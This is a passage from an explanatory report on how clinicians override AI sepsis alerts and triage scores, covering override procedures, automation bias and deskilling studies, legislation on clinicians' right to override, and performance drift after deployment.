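An override is a clinician's decision to act differently from what the tool advises. To judge whether a tool's advice contributed to a serious event, a reviewer has to know what staff did with the advice. The software may show only that somebody closed a message, which people do for many reasons other than overriding the advice.

### What counts as an override

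At the example hospital, a sepsis alert means that the triage nurse should call a doctor to the patient within ten minutes.

| What happens | Is it an override? |
|---|---|
| The nurse is with another patient and never sees the alert | No, because nobody made a decision |
| The nurse closes the alert because a doctor is already treating the patient for sepsis | No, because the care matches the advice |
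| The nurse examines the patient, finds only a sprained ankle and closes the alert | Yes |
| The nurse closes the alert without looking at the patient | Yes, though nobody has checked whether the alert was right |
| The nurse moves the patient up the queue but doesn't call a doctor | In part |
| The nurse calls a doctor to a patient who has no alert | No, because there was no advice to reject |

A triage score gives every patient a level, so the nurse can override it by raising or lowering that level. A hospital should count the two kinds of override separately, because raising the level risks over-triage and lowering it risks under-triage.

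Clinicians sometimes override a tool without recording it in the software. Dutch nurses who answer out-of-hours calls use the Netherlands Triage Standard, a program that turns a caller's answers into an urgency level using expert-written rules, not machine learning. In *Accuracy of telephone triage in patients suspected of transient ischaemic attack*, Erkelens, Rutten and colleagues (2020) replayed recordings of calls about possible strokes. In about a fifth of calls, the nurse had clearly overruled the program but had not entered the new level. For example, a nurse might promise an immediate ambulance while the record still showed a visit within three hours. Anyone counting overrides from the database would have mistaken these calls for agreement with the program.

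Records can also overstate disagreement. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examines a US alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. The alert fired 1,243 times, and the system counted 742 responses (59.6%) as overrides. But in 650 of those, users explained that they planned to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Some of them may have followed the advice later.

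### When there is no alert

If the vendor's claims hold, about 21 septic patients visit the example hospital each week and the alert misses four of them. Staff can't override an alert that never appeared, so they need another way to get a doctor quickly. The simplest is a concern call, which any member of staff can make about any patient. A doctor must answer it as fast as an alert. On a ward without a spare computer, staff can write the time on a red card and clip it to the chart.

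Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nurses triage waiting patients again. If the result is worrying, the nurse can make a concern call. AHRQ also advises hospitals to give frontline staff a way to flag worrying AI outputs, and to add AI categories to their incident reports. Hospitals can use these categories to find missed cases that would otherwise be recorded only as late treatment.

The screen should also distinguish a low score from no score. Even if the hospital meets its go-live criterion, one visit in ten may have no score within 30 minutes, and a nurse could easily read the blank as low risk.

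### Raising and lowering urgency

At Niagara Health, a hospital system in Ontario, nurses must give a reason for changing the calculated triage level, whether they raise or lower it. Other organizations make it easier to raise urgency than to lower it. When a patient's pain score doesn't fit their appearance, Southern Health, a Canadian health authority, lets nurses lower the triage level by only one step but raise it as far as they think necessary, as long as they document why. Anytime Pediatrics' *Triage Consultation with a Provider*, the policy of a US telephone service, forbids nurses to lower the recommended urgency at all.

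The argument for treating upward and downward overrides differently is that a patient whose level is wrongly lowered may die in the waiting room, whereas wrongly raising a patient's level usually takes time from other people. In the Dutch stroke calls, nurses changed the level for 42.6% of the 1,269 patients, and two-thirds of the changes were upward. Sensitivity rose from 72% to 86%, while specificity fell from 48% to 40%. Those percentages imply that about 97 more patients with a stroke or similar emergency got an adequate level, and about 46 more patients without one got too high a level.

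That trade-off looks good partly because half of these callers had had a stroke or transient ischemic attack. Sepsis is much rarer at the example hospital. If nurses there changed sensitivity and specificity by the same amounts, they would catch three more septic patients a week and move about 66 other patients up the queue unnecessarily.

Lowering urgency can be useful too. Spek, Venekamp and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of urgency allocation in patients with shortness of breath*, studied the same Dutch program in 1,833 callers. Nurses changed 553 urgency levels, 58.8% of them downwards and often after asking a doctor. After the changes, about 63 fewer people without a life-threatening illness had a high urgency level. A ban on lowering would have kept them in the urgent queue. Among the 305 callers who did have such an illness, the number with a high level fell from 170 to 165, a difference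 that could easily be due to chance.

Both Dutch studies cover telephone calls in a rich country where nurses can consult a doctor, so they can't settle the question for a crowded emergency department. In an invented example, a triage score rates 30 of the example hospital's 120 daily patients as urgent. If nurses may change levels freely, they raise ten patients to urgent and lower ten, so the urgent queue stays at 30. If lowering a patient needs a second opinion, they still raise ten but find a colleague in time to lower only four, and the queue grows to 36. At 15 minutes per patient, the six extra patients take up 90 minutes of a doctor's time each day, which delays care for others. If one in ten of the blocked changes would have been a dangerous mistake, the second-opinion rule prevents about four such mistakes a week.

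Whether the asymmetric rule is worthwhile depends on how long the urgent queue already is. Meyer, Meyer and Gaunt (2020), in *A response to an inaccurate interpretation*, a letter about South African triage, describe over-triage as the trade-off for not leaving an acutely ill patient in the non-urgent queue for many hours. But the rule loses much of its benefit when the urgent queue also takes many hours.

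A second opinion can also shorten the queue if someone is available to give it. *A Prospective, Observational Study Evaluating the Impact and Safety* reports on 15,196 calls in which nurses on a US telephone line consulted an emergency physician. The physician agreed with the software in 56% of calls, lowered the urgency in 34% and raised it in 10%.

For the example hospital, a sensible compromise is to let anyone raise a patient's urgency rating freely, require a reason for lowering it, and require a second opinion only for patients who would be in most danger if the nurse were wrong.

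### A written procedure

The example hospital's procedure could fit on one page:

1. The triage nurse goes to the patient within five minutes of an alert, repeats the vital signs, and decides within ten minutes of the alert whether to call a doctor. Nobody dismisses an alert from the screen alone.
2. Any nurse or doctor caring for the patient may override the tool. Clerks, students and relatives may not dismiss an alert, but they may raise a concern.
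3. Anyone who raises a patient's urgency acts first. They need no permission and no reason.
4. A nurse who dismisses an alert or lowers a triage level chooses a reason from a short list.
5. A second nurse or a doctor looks at the patient within ten minutes if the patient has a danger sign on the manual triage scale, if the predicted risk is very high, or if the nurse wants to lower the level by more than one step. The patient keeps the higher priority until then.
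6. If the two disagree, the higher urgency stands until a doctor has examined the patient. A nurse who thinks the doctor's decision is unsafe calls a more senior doctor.
7. A nurse alone at night may dismiss an ordinary alert. If the patient needs a second look, the nurse phones the doctor on call. If nobody answers within ten minutes, the patient keeps the higher priority and the nurse repeats the vital signs every 30 minutes.
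8. Every Monday, a senior nurse and a doctor spend an hour on the previous week's overrides and concerns, and then tell staff what they found.

Step 5 keeps the workload manageable by requiring a second opinion only for patients who meet the conditions. If staff dismiss four in five alerts, or 79 a week, a three-minute second opinion on each would take about four hours a week and interrupt a colleague about 11 times a day. If only ten of those patients meet the conditions, second opinions would take half an hour a week. The time limits are starting points, and the hospital should change them if staff can't keep to them.

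Step 6 matters in hospitals with a strong hierarchy. Staff apply the South African Triage Scale by hand. *Implementation and performance of the South African Triage Scale*, an account from Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, reports that the scale encourages a senior clinician to overrule its flow diagram when other clinical information justifies it. Allowing only senior clinicians to overrule would be dangerous if it stopped a junior nurse from raising a patient's urgency at 3 a.m. MeriTalk reports that Senator Ed Markey told a US Senate hearing he hears of nurses who can't override software without permission.

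Senator Markey's *Right to Override Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill, would require employers to let clinicians override AI outputs "in a timely manner" and to train them in when and how to do so. Employers would also need a committee that meets at least quarterly and has at least as many non-managers as managers. A small hospital could build this committee around its two weekly readers.

### Which reasons to offer

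A list of reasons is useful only if different answers lead to different actions.

| Reason on the list | What the weekly readers do |
|---|---|
| Examined the patient, no sign of infection | Check what happened to the patient |
| Doctor already treating suspected sepsis | Count it as agreement |
| Wrong or missing data | Find the source of the error and tell the vendor if necessary |
| Repeat alert, patient already checked | Count the repeats |
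| Will check again at a stated time | Confirm that somebody did |
| No doctor, bed or drug available | Report the shortage to the managers |
| Other | Read the note |

Many lists of override reasons leave out shortages, perhaps because they are embarrassing. *Performance of the Dutch Triage standard in managing fever in children* explains that Dutch nurses may overrule the program because of a busy schedule or a gut feeling. If a nurse lowers a child's urgency because the clinic is full, and the only reason on the list is clinical disagreement, anyone reviewing the overrides will wrongly conclude that the tool rated the child too high.

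The wording of override reasons also needs to suit both raising and lowering a patient's assigned urgency. *Effect of training on nurse agreement using an electronic triage system* describes an older Canadian triage program that offered nurses reasons such as "impression of higher acuity" and "pain score not equal to presentation". The second could justify a change in either direction, so the hospital would also have to record whether the nurse raised or lowered the urgency.

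If a reason is compulsory, a nurse in a hurry may choose the first one on the list, but making it optional loses information. In the Dutch program, nurses are expected to record a reason but can finish without one. The example hospital could require one tap for a dismissal and leave the free text optional. In the US blood pressure study, 98 free-text comments included information the fixed list had not captured, such as that some doctors thought the decision belonged to a colleague and some patients couldn't tolerate the recommended drug.

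### Why the override rate is a poor measure

The example hospital gets about 99 alerts a week, of which 82 are false. Staff who judged every alert perfectly would override 83% of them. If a manager capped overrides at half of all alerts, staff would have to call a doctor to at least 33 patients a week who don't have sepsis.

A two-by-two table is more informative. The one below shows an invented week in which staff saw every alert. An alert counts as followed if staff treated the patient, even if they had already suspected sepsis.

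| | Staff followed | Staff overrode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert was right | 16 | 1 | 17 |
| Alert was wrong | 4 | 78 | 82 |
| Total | 20 | 79 | 99 |

The two rates that matter are the share of wrong alerts that staff overrode (78/82, or 95%) and the share of correct alerts that they overrode (1/17, or 6%).

If tired staff override 65 of the wrong alerts and 14 of the right ones, they still override 79 of 99, or 80%, so the raw rate is unchanged. But they now override 82% of the right alerts, and 14 septic patients a week lose the benefit of the warning.

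Even the 6% figure is too favourable, because most correct alerts concern patients whom staff already suspect of having sepsis. In the three weeks after go-live described earlier, nurses saw 12 correct alerts that came before anyone suspected sepsis, and they overrode three (25%). This rate better reflects how staff respond to new information, but with about four such alerts a week, the hospital would need three months to estimate it to within 12 percentage points.

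To fill in the table, doctors must decide which patients had sepsis. Reading all 99 charts at ten minutes each would take more than 16 hours a week, and in an hour the weekly readers can read about six. They could instead use a targeted search, as in the silent trial, and start with overridden alerts whose patients later received intravenous antibiotics, went to intensive care, returned within three days or died. Both searches can miss patients who die at home.

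*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a 2026 review, warns managers against relying on a single override rate. An override may be a reasonable response to a duplicate message or a known exception. The review recommends also tracking response times, reasons and later harm.

### Alert fatigue and interruptions

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention caused by seeing too many alerts, especially false ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that override rates for medication alerts can exceed 90%, and describes how overriding becomes a habit, so that clinicians override correct alerts too.

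The evidence on how many alerts are too many is weak. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a study in British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than nurses who received fewer than ten. The study was cross-sectional and relied partly on the nurses' own accounts, so busier wards might explain both the loss of vigilance and the overrides. The example hospital's sepsis tool produces only about five alerts a shift, but its nurses may also get alerts from monitors, drug-checking software and the laboratory system, so the managers should count alerts from every source.

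Clinicians are right to override some alerts every time. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a reminder to check a patient's home medicines on admission to hospital that also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the record. The hospital needs to correct the rule that triggers this alert, because more training for the clinician would not help.

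How an alert appears also affects what staff do with it. At Penda Health, the Kenyan clinic network, clinicians first had to press a button to get AI advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Korom and colleagues report that the second version of AI Consult ran automatically in the background. A serious (red) warning opened a window that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing, while a moderate (yellow) one only showed a ringing bell on the screen, which the clinician could ignore.

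This arrangement works only if red warnings are selective. In early tests, the tool gave red warnings for incomplete patient histories so often that Penda relaxed the standard for histories but kept red warnings for missing vital signs. The engineers found that acknowledging one red warning could trigger another, trapping clinicians in a loop of pop-ups. During the later study, the share of visits with an initial red warning fell from 45% to 35%, which the researchers take as a sign that clinicians had learned to avoid the errors that triggered the warnings.

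A compulsory acknowledgement is evidence of little more than a click, as the low uptake of red alerts in the later Kenyan trial suggests. It also doesn't help a nurse who is away from the screen. With one nurse on duty, the example hospital would do better to send alerts to a phone or pager the nurse carries. Interrupting the nurse is reasonable for five alerts a shift. If a tool produced 30, the hospital could interrupt only for the highest scores and put the rest on a list that the nurse checks every 15 minutes.

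Reviewers of the research on medication alerts suggest similar tiers and requiring clinicians to give a reason when they override the most severe alerts. Most of the support for both measures comes from single-site studies that showed they were feasible.

### Who gets the blame

A nurse may be disciplined for overriding a sepsis alert that proves correct, or criticized for following a false one if a patient with a heart attack waits longer as a result. Liz Ortega, a California legislator, told Capitol Weekly that nurses in her state described this as a double bind because their managers expected them to follow the software.

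Her bill, AB 2575, would have prohibited employers from retaliating against workers for relying on a tool or declining to. According to CalMatters' *AB 2575* (2026), it would also have barred a company or hospital sued by a patient from arguing that the nurse's failure to override was a "superseding cause", meaning a later event that ends the defendant's liability for the harm. The same source reports that the governor vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026. He objected that its standard of proof was impractical and that the state's labour commissioner lacked the expertise to judge medical care, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026).

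The governor did sign AB 1979, which from January 2027 requires California health facilities to take reasonable steps to ensure that clinicians use independent judgement when AI informs care. This gives clinicians a clearer right to disagree with a tool, but not the specific protection from retaliation that AB 2575 offered. Another new law, SB 947, provides some indirect help. According to Holland & Knight, from July 2027 employers may not discipline a worker based on software output alone. A hospital therefore could not punish a nurse just because a program had ranked her overrides as unusual.

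None of this covers a nurse in Nairobi or Port Moresby, whose position depends on local law. But any hospital can promise not to discipline staff who followed the procedure, whether they accepted or rejected the tool's advice, and to judge them on what they could have known at the time. Suppose a nurse examines a flagged patient, finds normal vital signs, records a reason and dismisses the alert, and the patient develops sepsis six hours later. She should be as safe from discipline as a colleague who acted on an alert and called a doctor to a patient with a harmless virus. The promise would not cover a nurse who recorded an examination that never happened.

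The hospital needs such a rule because even careful staff will make mistakes, about 50 a year at one wrong override a week. If the hospital punished each one, nurses would have good reason to stop dismissing alerts, and the doctors would get up to 99 calls a week instead of 20. Fear may also affect whether nurses want to use a tool. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention*, a survey at nine Shanghai emergency departments with the same AI triage system, links both factors to nurses' willingness to use it. A survey of this kind can't establish causation.

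The weekly readers should leave names out of their reports and speak privately to a nurse whose case they want to understand. The U.S. Senate bill would go further by prohibiting employers from sharing override data that identifies a clinician, except in malpractice cases and other legal proceedings. A hospital that promises its nurses confidentiality should tell them that a court may still see the record.

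## How well clinicians judge when to disagree

The right to override protects patients only if clinicians use it more often when the tool is wrong than when it is right. They can fail by ignoring good advice or by following bad advice. Most of the evidence on bad advice comes from experiments with written cases or images. For good advice, there is a large Kenyan review of decisions about real patients.

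### Ignoring good advice

In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, Agweyu and colleagues had their panel of family physicians review 1,000 red alerts, the tool's most serious warnings. The panel rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of the alerts, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinician's decision was justified in only 28.4%.

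A flow diagram in the paper shows how these judgements fit together.

| Panel's rating of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and appropriate | 180 | 532 | 206 | 918 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Unsafe or inappropriate | 9 | 16 | 17 | 42 |
| All alerts | 195 | 573 | 232 | 1,000 |
| Decisions the panel thought justified | 180 | 86 | 18 | 284 |

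The panel thought that 92% of the decisions to follow the advice fully were justified, compared with 15% of the decisions to follow it partly and 8% of the decisions to reject it. About two-thirds of the decisions the panel thought unjustified were decisions to follow the advice partly.

Clinicians could tell safe advice from unsafe advice to some extent. They rejected 40% of the unsafe advice outright, compared with 22% of the safe advice, a difference that is probably not due to chance. But unsafe advice was so rare that they rejected about 12 safe recommendations for each unsafe one. Assuming the panel's ratings are right, these rejections did more good than harm only if following unsafe advice is, on average, more than about 12 times as harmful as ignoring safe advice. That is possible, since a wrong drug dose can kill and a missing follow-up date usually doesn't, but the ratings don't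 measure harm.

The balance is different for the example hospital's sepsis alert, which is usually wrong. In the invented week described earlier, staff overrode 79 alerts, of which 78 were wrong.

The panel may also have judged the Kenyan clinicians too harshly, because it worked from the records. A red alert might recommend a malaria test, a different antibiotic and a return visit. If the clinician does all three but doesn't write down that they told the mother to come back, the record shows partial compliance. Reviewers also can't tell that a patient refused a test or couldn't pay for it unless someone recorded that.

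Another problem is that the panel may have approved a decision mainly when it matched the panel's own view of the advice. The panel approved 180 of the decisions to follow advice fully, and 180 of the fully followed alerts contained safe advice. It approved 18 rejections, and 17 of the rejected alerts contained unsafe advice. The diagram doesn't show whether these were the same cases. If the panel did judge decisions this way, we can learn little from the 28.4% about whether the clinicians had good reasons.

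Vyonne Njeri, the clinical officer whose patient had a heart defect, told Michigan Public that she finds the tool's advice helpful about half the time and that the rest is seldom wrong. Her team may see five or six patients an hour. A clinician with ten minutes per patient could reasonably skip advice that is safe but adds little. The panel's categories don't separate this kind of advice from advice that would have changed the outcome.

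Doctors can fail to benefit from a good tool even when they have time to use it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a randomized trial in which doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%. Some doctors may have dismissed correct answers, though others may have asked the model the wrong questions.

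### Following bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when one's own judgement or the evidence contradicts it. The most direct way to measure it is to ask people for an answer, show them the machine's answer, and count how often they switch from a correct answer to a wrong one.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography experiment, compared participants' accuracy before and after they saw the AI's decision and a map of the image areas it was based on.

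| Participants | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All | +13.4 points | −4.8 points |
| Students | +13.0 points | −9.6 points |

At these rates, AI feedback improves average accuracy as long as the AI is right more than 26% of the time, or 42% for students. (The first figure is 4.8 / (13.4 + 4.8).) Most products would easily exceed both thresholds. But the students' accuracy on images showing disease fell by 3.4 points overall, so average accuracy could improve even as more patients with disease are missed.

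The effect of automation bias can be much larger. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which software suggested a cancer-suspicion category for each mammogram. When the suggestion was correct, readers chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy was 19.8% among inexperienced readers, 24.8% among moderately experienced readers and 45.5% among the most experienced. Automation bias doesn't explain the whole gap, because unaided readers also misclassify some images.

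The evidence closest to under-resourced hospitals comes from a randomized trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. It tested 44 physicians in 2025 who had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

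Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the faulty set scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. These scores cover all six cases, including three in which the recommendations were unaltered. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the errors lowered the unadjusted reasoning score by an average of about 23 points on the other three.

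The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show that faulty advice is worse than none. Physicians who ignored a faulty recommendation would still have scored lower than colleagues helped by a correct one. Errors in half the cases are also far more frequent than unsafe advice was in the Kenyan review (4.2%). But the physicians had about 12 minutes per case, with no patient to examine and no queue outside. *Trust or Verify?*, the trial's protocol, suggests that long shifts and reduced vigilance may increase uncritical acceptance. The trial did not test this, but if it is true, uncritical acceptance could be more common on night shifts.

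There is less evidence about nurses, who do most triage. Most participants in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small 2026 experiment, were nurses. They reported less trust in incorrect recommendations than in correct ones, yet accepted half of the incorrect ones. So a hospital can't rely on a staff survey about trust to learn what nurses do with a wrong score. The same paper contrasts its result with a study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI advice and mostly trusted themselves. As specialists judging images in their own field, they may have had more reason to trust their own judgment.

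Experience seems to help clinicians judge when to disagree. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, those with more training had much lower odds of automation bias (odds ratio 0.09), though the sample was small and the cases were text descriptions. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of software that looks for collapsed lungs, concludes from earlier research that junior doctors gain most from a correct alert and can be harmed most by a wrong one. A good triage score could therefore be most helpful to a junior nurse alone at night, who is also the least likely to notice when it is wrong.

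A tool can also influence people who don't change their answer. Radiology residents in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* sometimes became more or less confident in their mammogram rating after seeing the AI's output, but did not change it. Their main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. If a low score reassures a nurse, she may wait longer before checking the patient again, and override records would not show the delay.

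### Whether staff lose skills

Automation bias affects individual decisions made with the tool's advice in view. Clinicians who use a tool for months may also get worse at working without it, which matters in hospitals where the power or the network often fails.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, but used it only on certain days. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

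Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study had no comparison centre without AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study didn't record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how many growths they find.

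Another figure from the study supports this doubt. Doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had found before it was introduced. Randomized trials suggest the software should have raised that rate by about eight points. Either the patients or working conditions had changed, or the doctors had lost enough skill to cancel out the software's help. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials may have exaggerated the benefit, because doctors in the trials' comparison groups could have lost skill too. Replying later to letters about the study, they called it hypothesis-generating.

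*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no such loss. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
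|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors' later figure of 36.3% may overstate any lasting improvement. Three of the seven, who had the lowest rates at the start, did 25 or fewer colonoscopies each in the last period, so the other doctors' higher rates counted for more. After adjustment for differences between doctors, the odds ratio compared with the first period was 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) for the inexperienced doctors and 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) for the experienced doctors. The Polish study's estimate of 0.69 lies outside both intervals, so a loss that large seems unlikely in Norway, but a smaller one remains possible. The result is weaker for the inexperienced doctors, the group of most interest here, because three of them did so few later colonoscopies.

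We can't tell from either study what happens to a junior nurse or clinical officer who has used a triage score since the first day of work. The Polish doctors already had a skill they could lose, but a nurse who starts with the score might never develop one. The Norwegian results are some evidence that using AI for a while doesn't make less experienced staff worse, but they also suggest that staff may learn little from it. Senior staff, where present, can correct and explain a junior's mistakes. Njeri compared AI Consult to "having a superior", and in a clinic without one, withdrawing the tool to protect skills could harm patients more than the loss of skill would.

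van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, propose regular practice with the AI off and separate checks of performance with and without it. These are sensible ideas, but nobody has yet shown that they preserve skill.

### Which remedies work and what they cost

The simplest remedy is for clinicians to record their own judgement before they see the tool's. Participants in the radiography experiment did this and still changed correct answers, so it doesn't prevent automation bias. It is unknown whether they would have done worse if they had seen the AI's answer first. But if the triage nurse at the example hospital taps "infection suspected" or "not suspected" for every patient before any score appears, the hospital can count how often an alert changes her mind, and in which direction. She also practises unaided judgement on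 every patient without anyone switching the tool off.

There is better evidence for showing clinicians how uncertain the advice is. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases and let them consult ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. One randomly assigned group also saw the model's average accuracy on a standard test, and a rating and coloured light for each recommendation based on three other language models' assessments. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher.

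We can't tell which part of the display helped. The case-by-case light seems more likely, because a general warning can fail. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that clinicians followed incorrect advice on chest X-rays even after being told the system was unreliable. But the light would show green beside a wrong answer if all three models made the same mistake. A small hospital can't build such a display itself and would have to ask the vendor for one.

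In Pakistan, physicians were still vulnerable to planted errors after 20 hours of training. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the problem. Training may also help when clinicians rely on a tool too little. OpenAI reports that helping clinicians understand why and how to use AI Consult was "crucial for uptake", but this is a supplier's account, and greater uptake would include more use of the unsafe 4%.

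Feedback on past overrides teaches staff about their own patients, but slowly. If 12 nurses share triage at the example hospital and the team overrides one correct alert a week, each nurse makes about four such mistakes a year. The weekly readers will miss some of them. Penda's clinics already had regular audits and performance feedback, yet the panel disagreed with most responses to red alerts. That feedback covered care in general, so this result is only weak evidence about feedback on overrides.

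A hospital can collect responses to wrong advice faster by using made-up test cases. A doctor writes ten short cases, gives four of them a wrong score and asks each nurse what she would do. With 12 nurses, this gives 48 responses to wrong advice, enough to estimate how often nurses accept it to within about 14 percentage points. The actual margin is somewhat wider because each nurse answers four times. The other six cases need correct scores, or nurses will learn to reject everything. None of the experiments here tested whether such exercises improve later decisions, so their proven use is to measure how often nurses accept wrong advice. The hospital should run them on paper, because a false alert about a real patient would take a nurse away from someone else.

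The table gives invented but plausible yearly costs for the example hospital.

| Remedy | Staff hours a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement first | 61 | 5 seconds for each of 43,800 visits |
| Uncertainty display | almost none | the vendor does the work |
| Planted cases | 32 | four half-hour sessions for 12 nurses, plus 8 hours of a doctor's time |
| Feedback on overrides | 156 | the two readers' weekly hour, plus 5 minutes a week for each nurse |
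| Training like that in Pakistan | 240 | 20 hours for each of 12 nurses |

The long course is the hardest to find time for, since it takes six weeks of one nurse's full-time work and the hospital would have to repeat it as staff leave. Two-thirds of the time needed for feedback is the readers' time, which the override procedure already requires. A hospital that can spare only about 90 more hours could start by having nurses make their own judgement before they see the score, and by planting test cases with wrong scores. If nurses accept most of the wrong scores, managers would have a reason to find time for training, or to stop using the score when a junior nurse is alone.

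## How performance changes after go-live

The example hospital's silent trial measures how well the sepsis alert works in one month. Afterwards the alert may get better or worse, even if nobody at the hospital changes it. Drift is a change after go-live in the data, patients, clinical practice or software that alters how well a tool performs. Each kind of change leaves different signs, which can help staff find the cause.

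### New equipment, units and forms

When a hospital replaces a blood analyser, changes a unit or redesigns a form, the tool receives different inputs for the same patient. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, warns that new analysers, reference ranges or report formats can make an earlier evaluation of a tool less valid.

Suppose the example hospital's laboratory starts reporting lactate in milligrams per decilitre instead of millimoles per litre. A normal result of 1 becomes 9, which would count as a sign of severe illness in an alert that uses lactate. The number of alerts would jump on a single day, and all the extra alerts would be for patients with a lactate result. An error from new thermometers that read half a degree too low would be harder to notice. A few fevers would go unrecorded and a few alerts would not fire, but the weekly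 number of alerts might fall by less than it normally varies.

The measured examples come from breast screening in rich countries. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* tested one AI reader on images from three mammography devices. When the researchers gave each device its own threshold, the number of flagged mammograms fell by nearly a third. They didn't follow a hospital as it changed devices, but a hospital that kept its old threshold on a new device could see a sudden change in the number of flagged images. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Google's mammography software did well on 115,973 past mammograms from the British health service. When the researchers ran it on live cases at 12 sites, the data had shifted enough that the threshold needed adjusting.

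### Epidemics, closures and bad weather

The best-known example of a change in the patient population dates from early 2020. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from Epic's first sepsis model before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case.

| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the 24 hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
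| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but this explains only part of the rise in the share of patients who triggered an alert. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered one, the share would have risen only to 14%. The number of alerts also rose by 43%, although there were 35% fewer patients.

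The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. The researchers did not measure the model's accuracy, so the surge in alerts doesn't show that the model was wrong. Many COVID-19 patients were dangerously ill, and a good model should have flagged some of them. But even correct alerts take up nurses' time, and the hospitals had designed their sepsis response mainly for bacterial infections. The increase was less consistent at smaller hospitals than at larger ones.

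Documented cases of drift after a nearby hospital closes are hard to find, but the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a closure brings the example hospital 30 extra visits a day, three of them by patients with sepsis, for a daily total of 150 visits and six septic patients. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the tool produces 19.2 alerts a day instead of 14.1, and PPV rises from 17% to 25%. That is 6.4 alerts per shift, above the limit of six that the hospital set before go-live. Specificity might also fall if the new patients without sepsis are sicker than the old ones.

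Some changes last only a few days. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) used a new logging protocol to follow an Epic model that predicts which patients will miss appointments at the Mount Sinai health system in New York. Patients normally missed 18.8% of appointments, but the share rose by an average of 5.5 percentage points during heat waves, floods and storms. The model's AUROC fell by up to 0.084 from its usual 0.646, to about 0.56, which is not far above chance. Patients who normally attend may stay at home because the road is flooded, which nothing in their records predicts.

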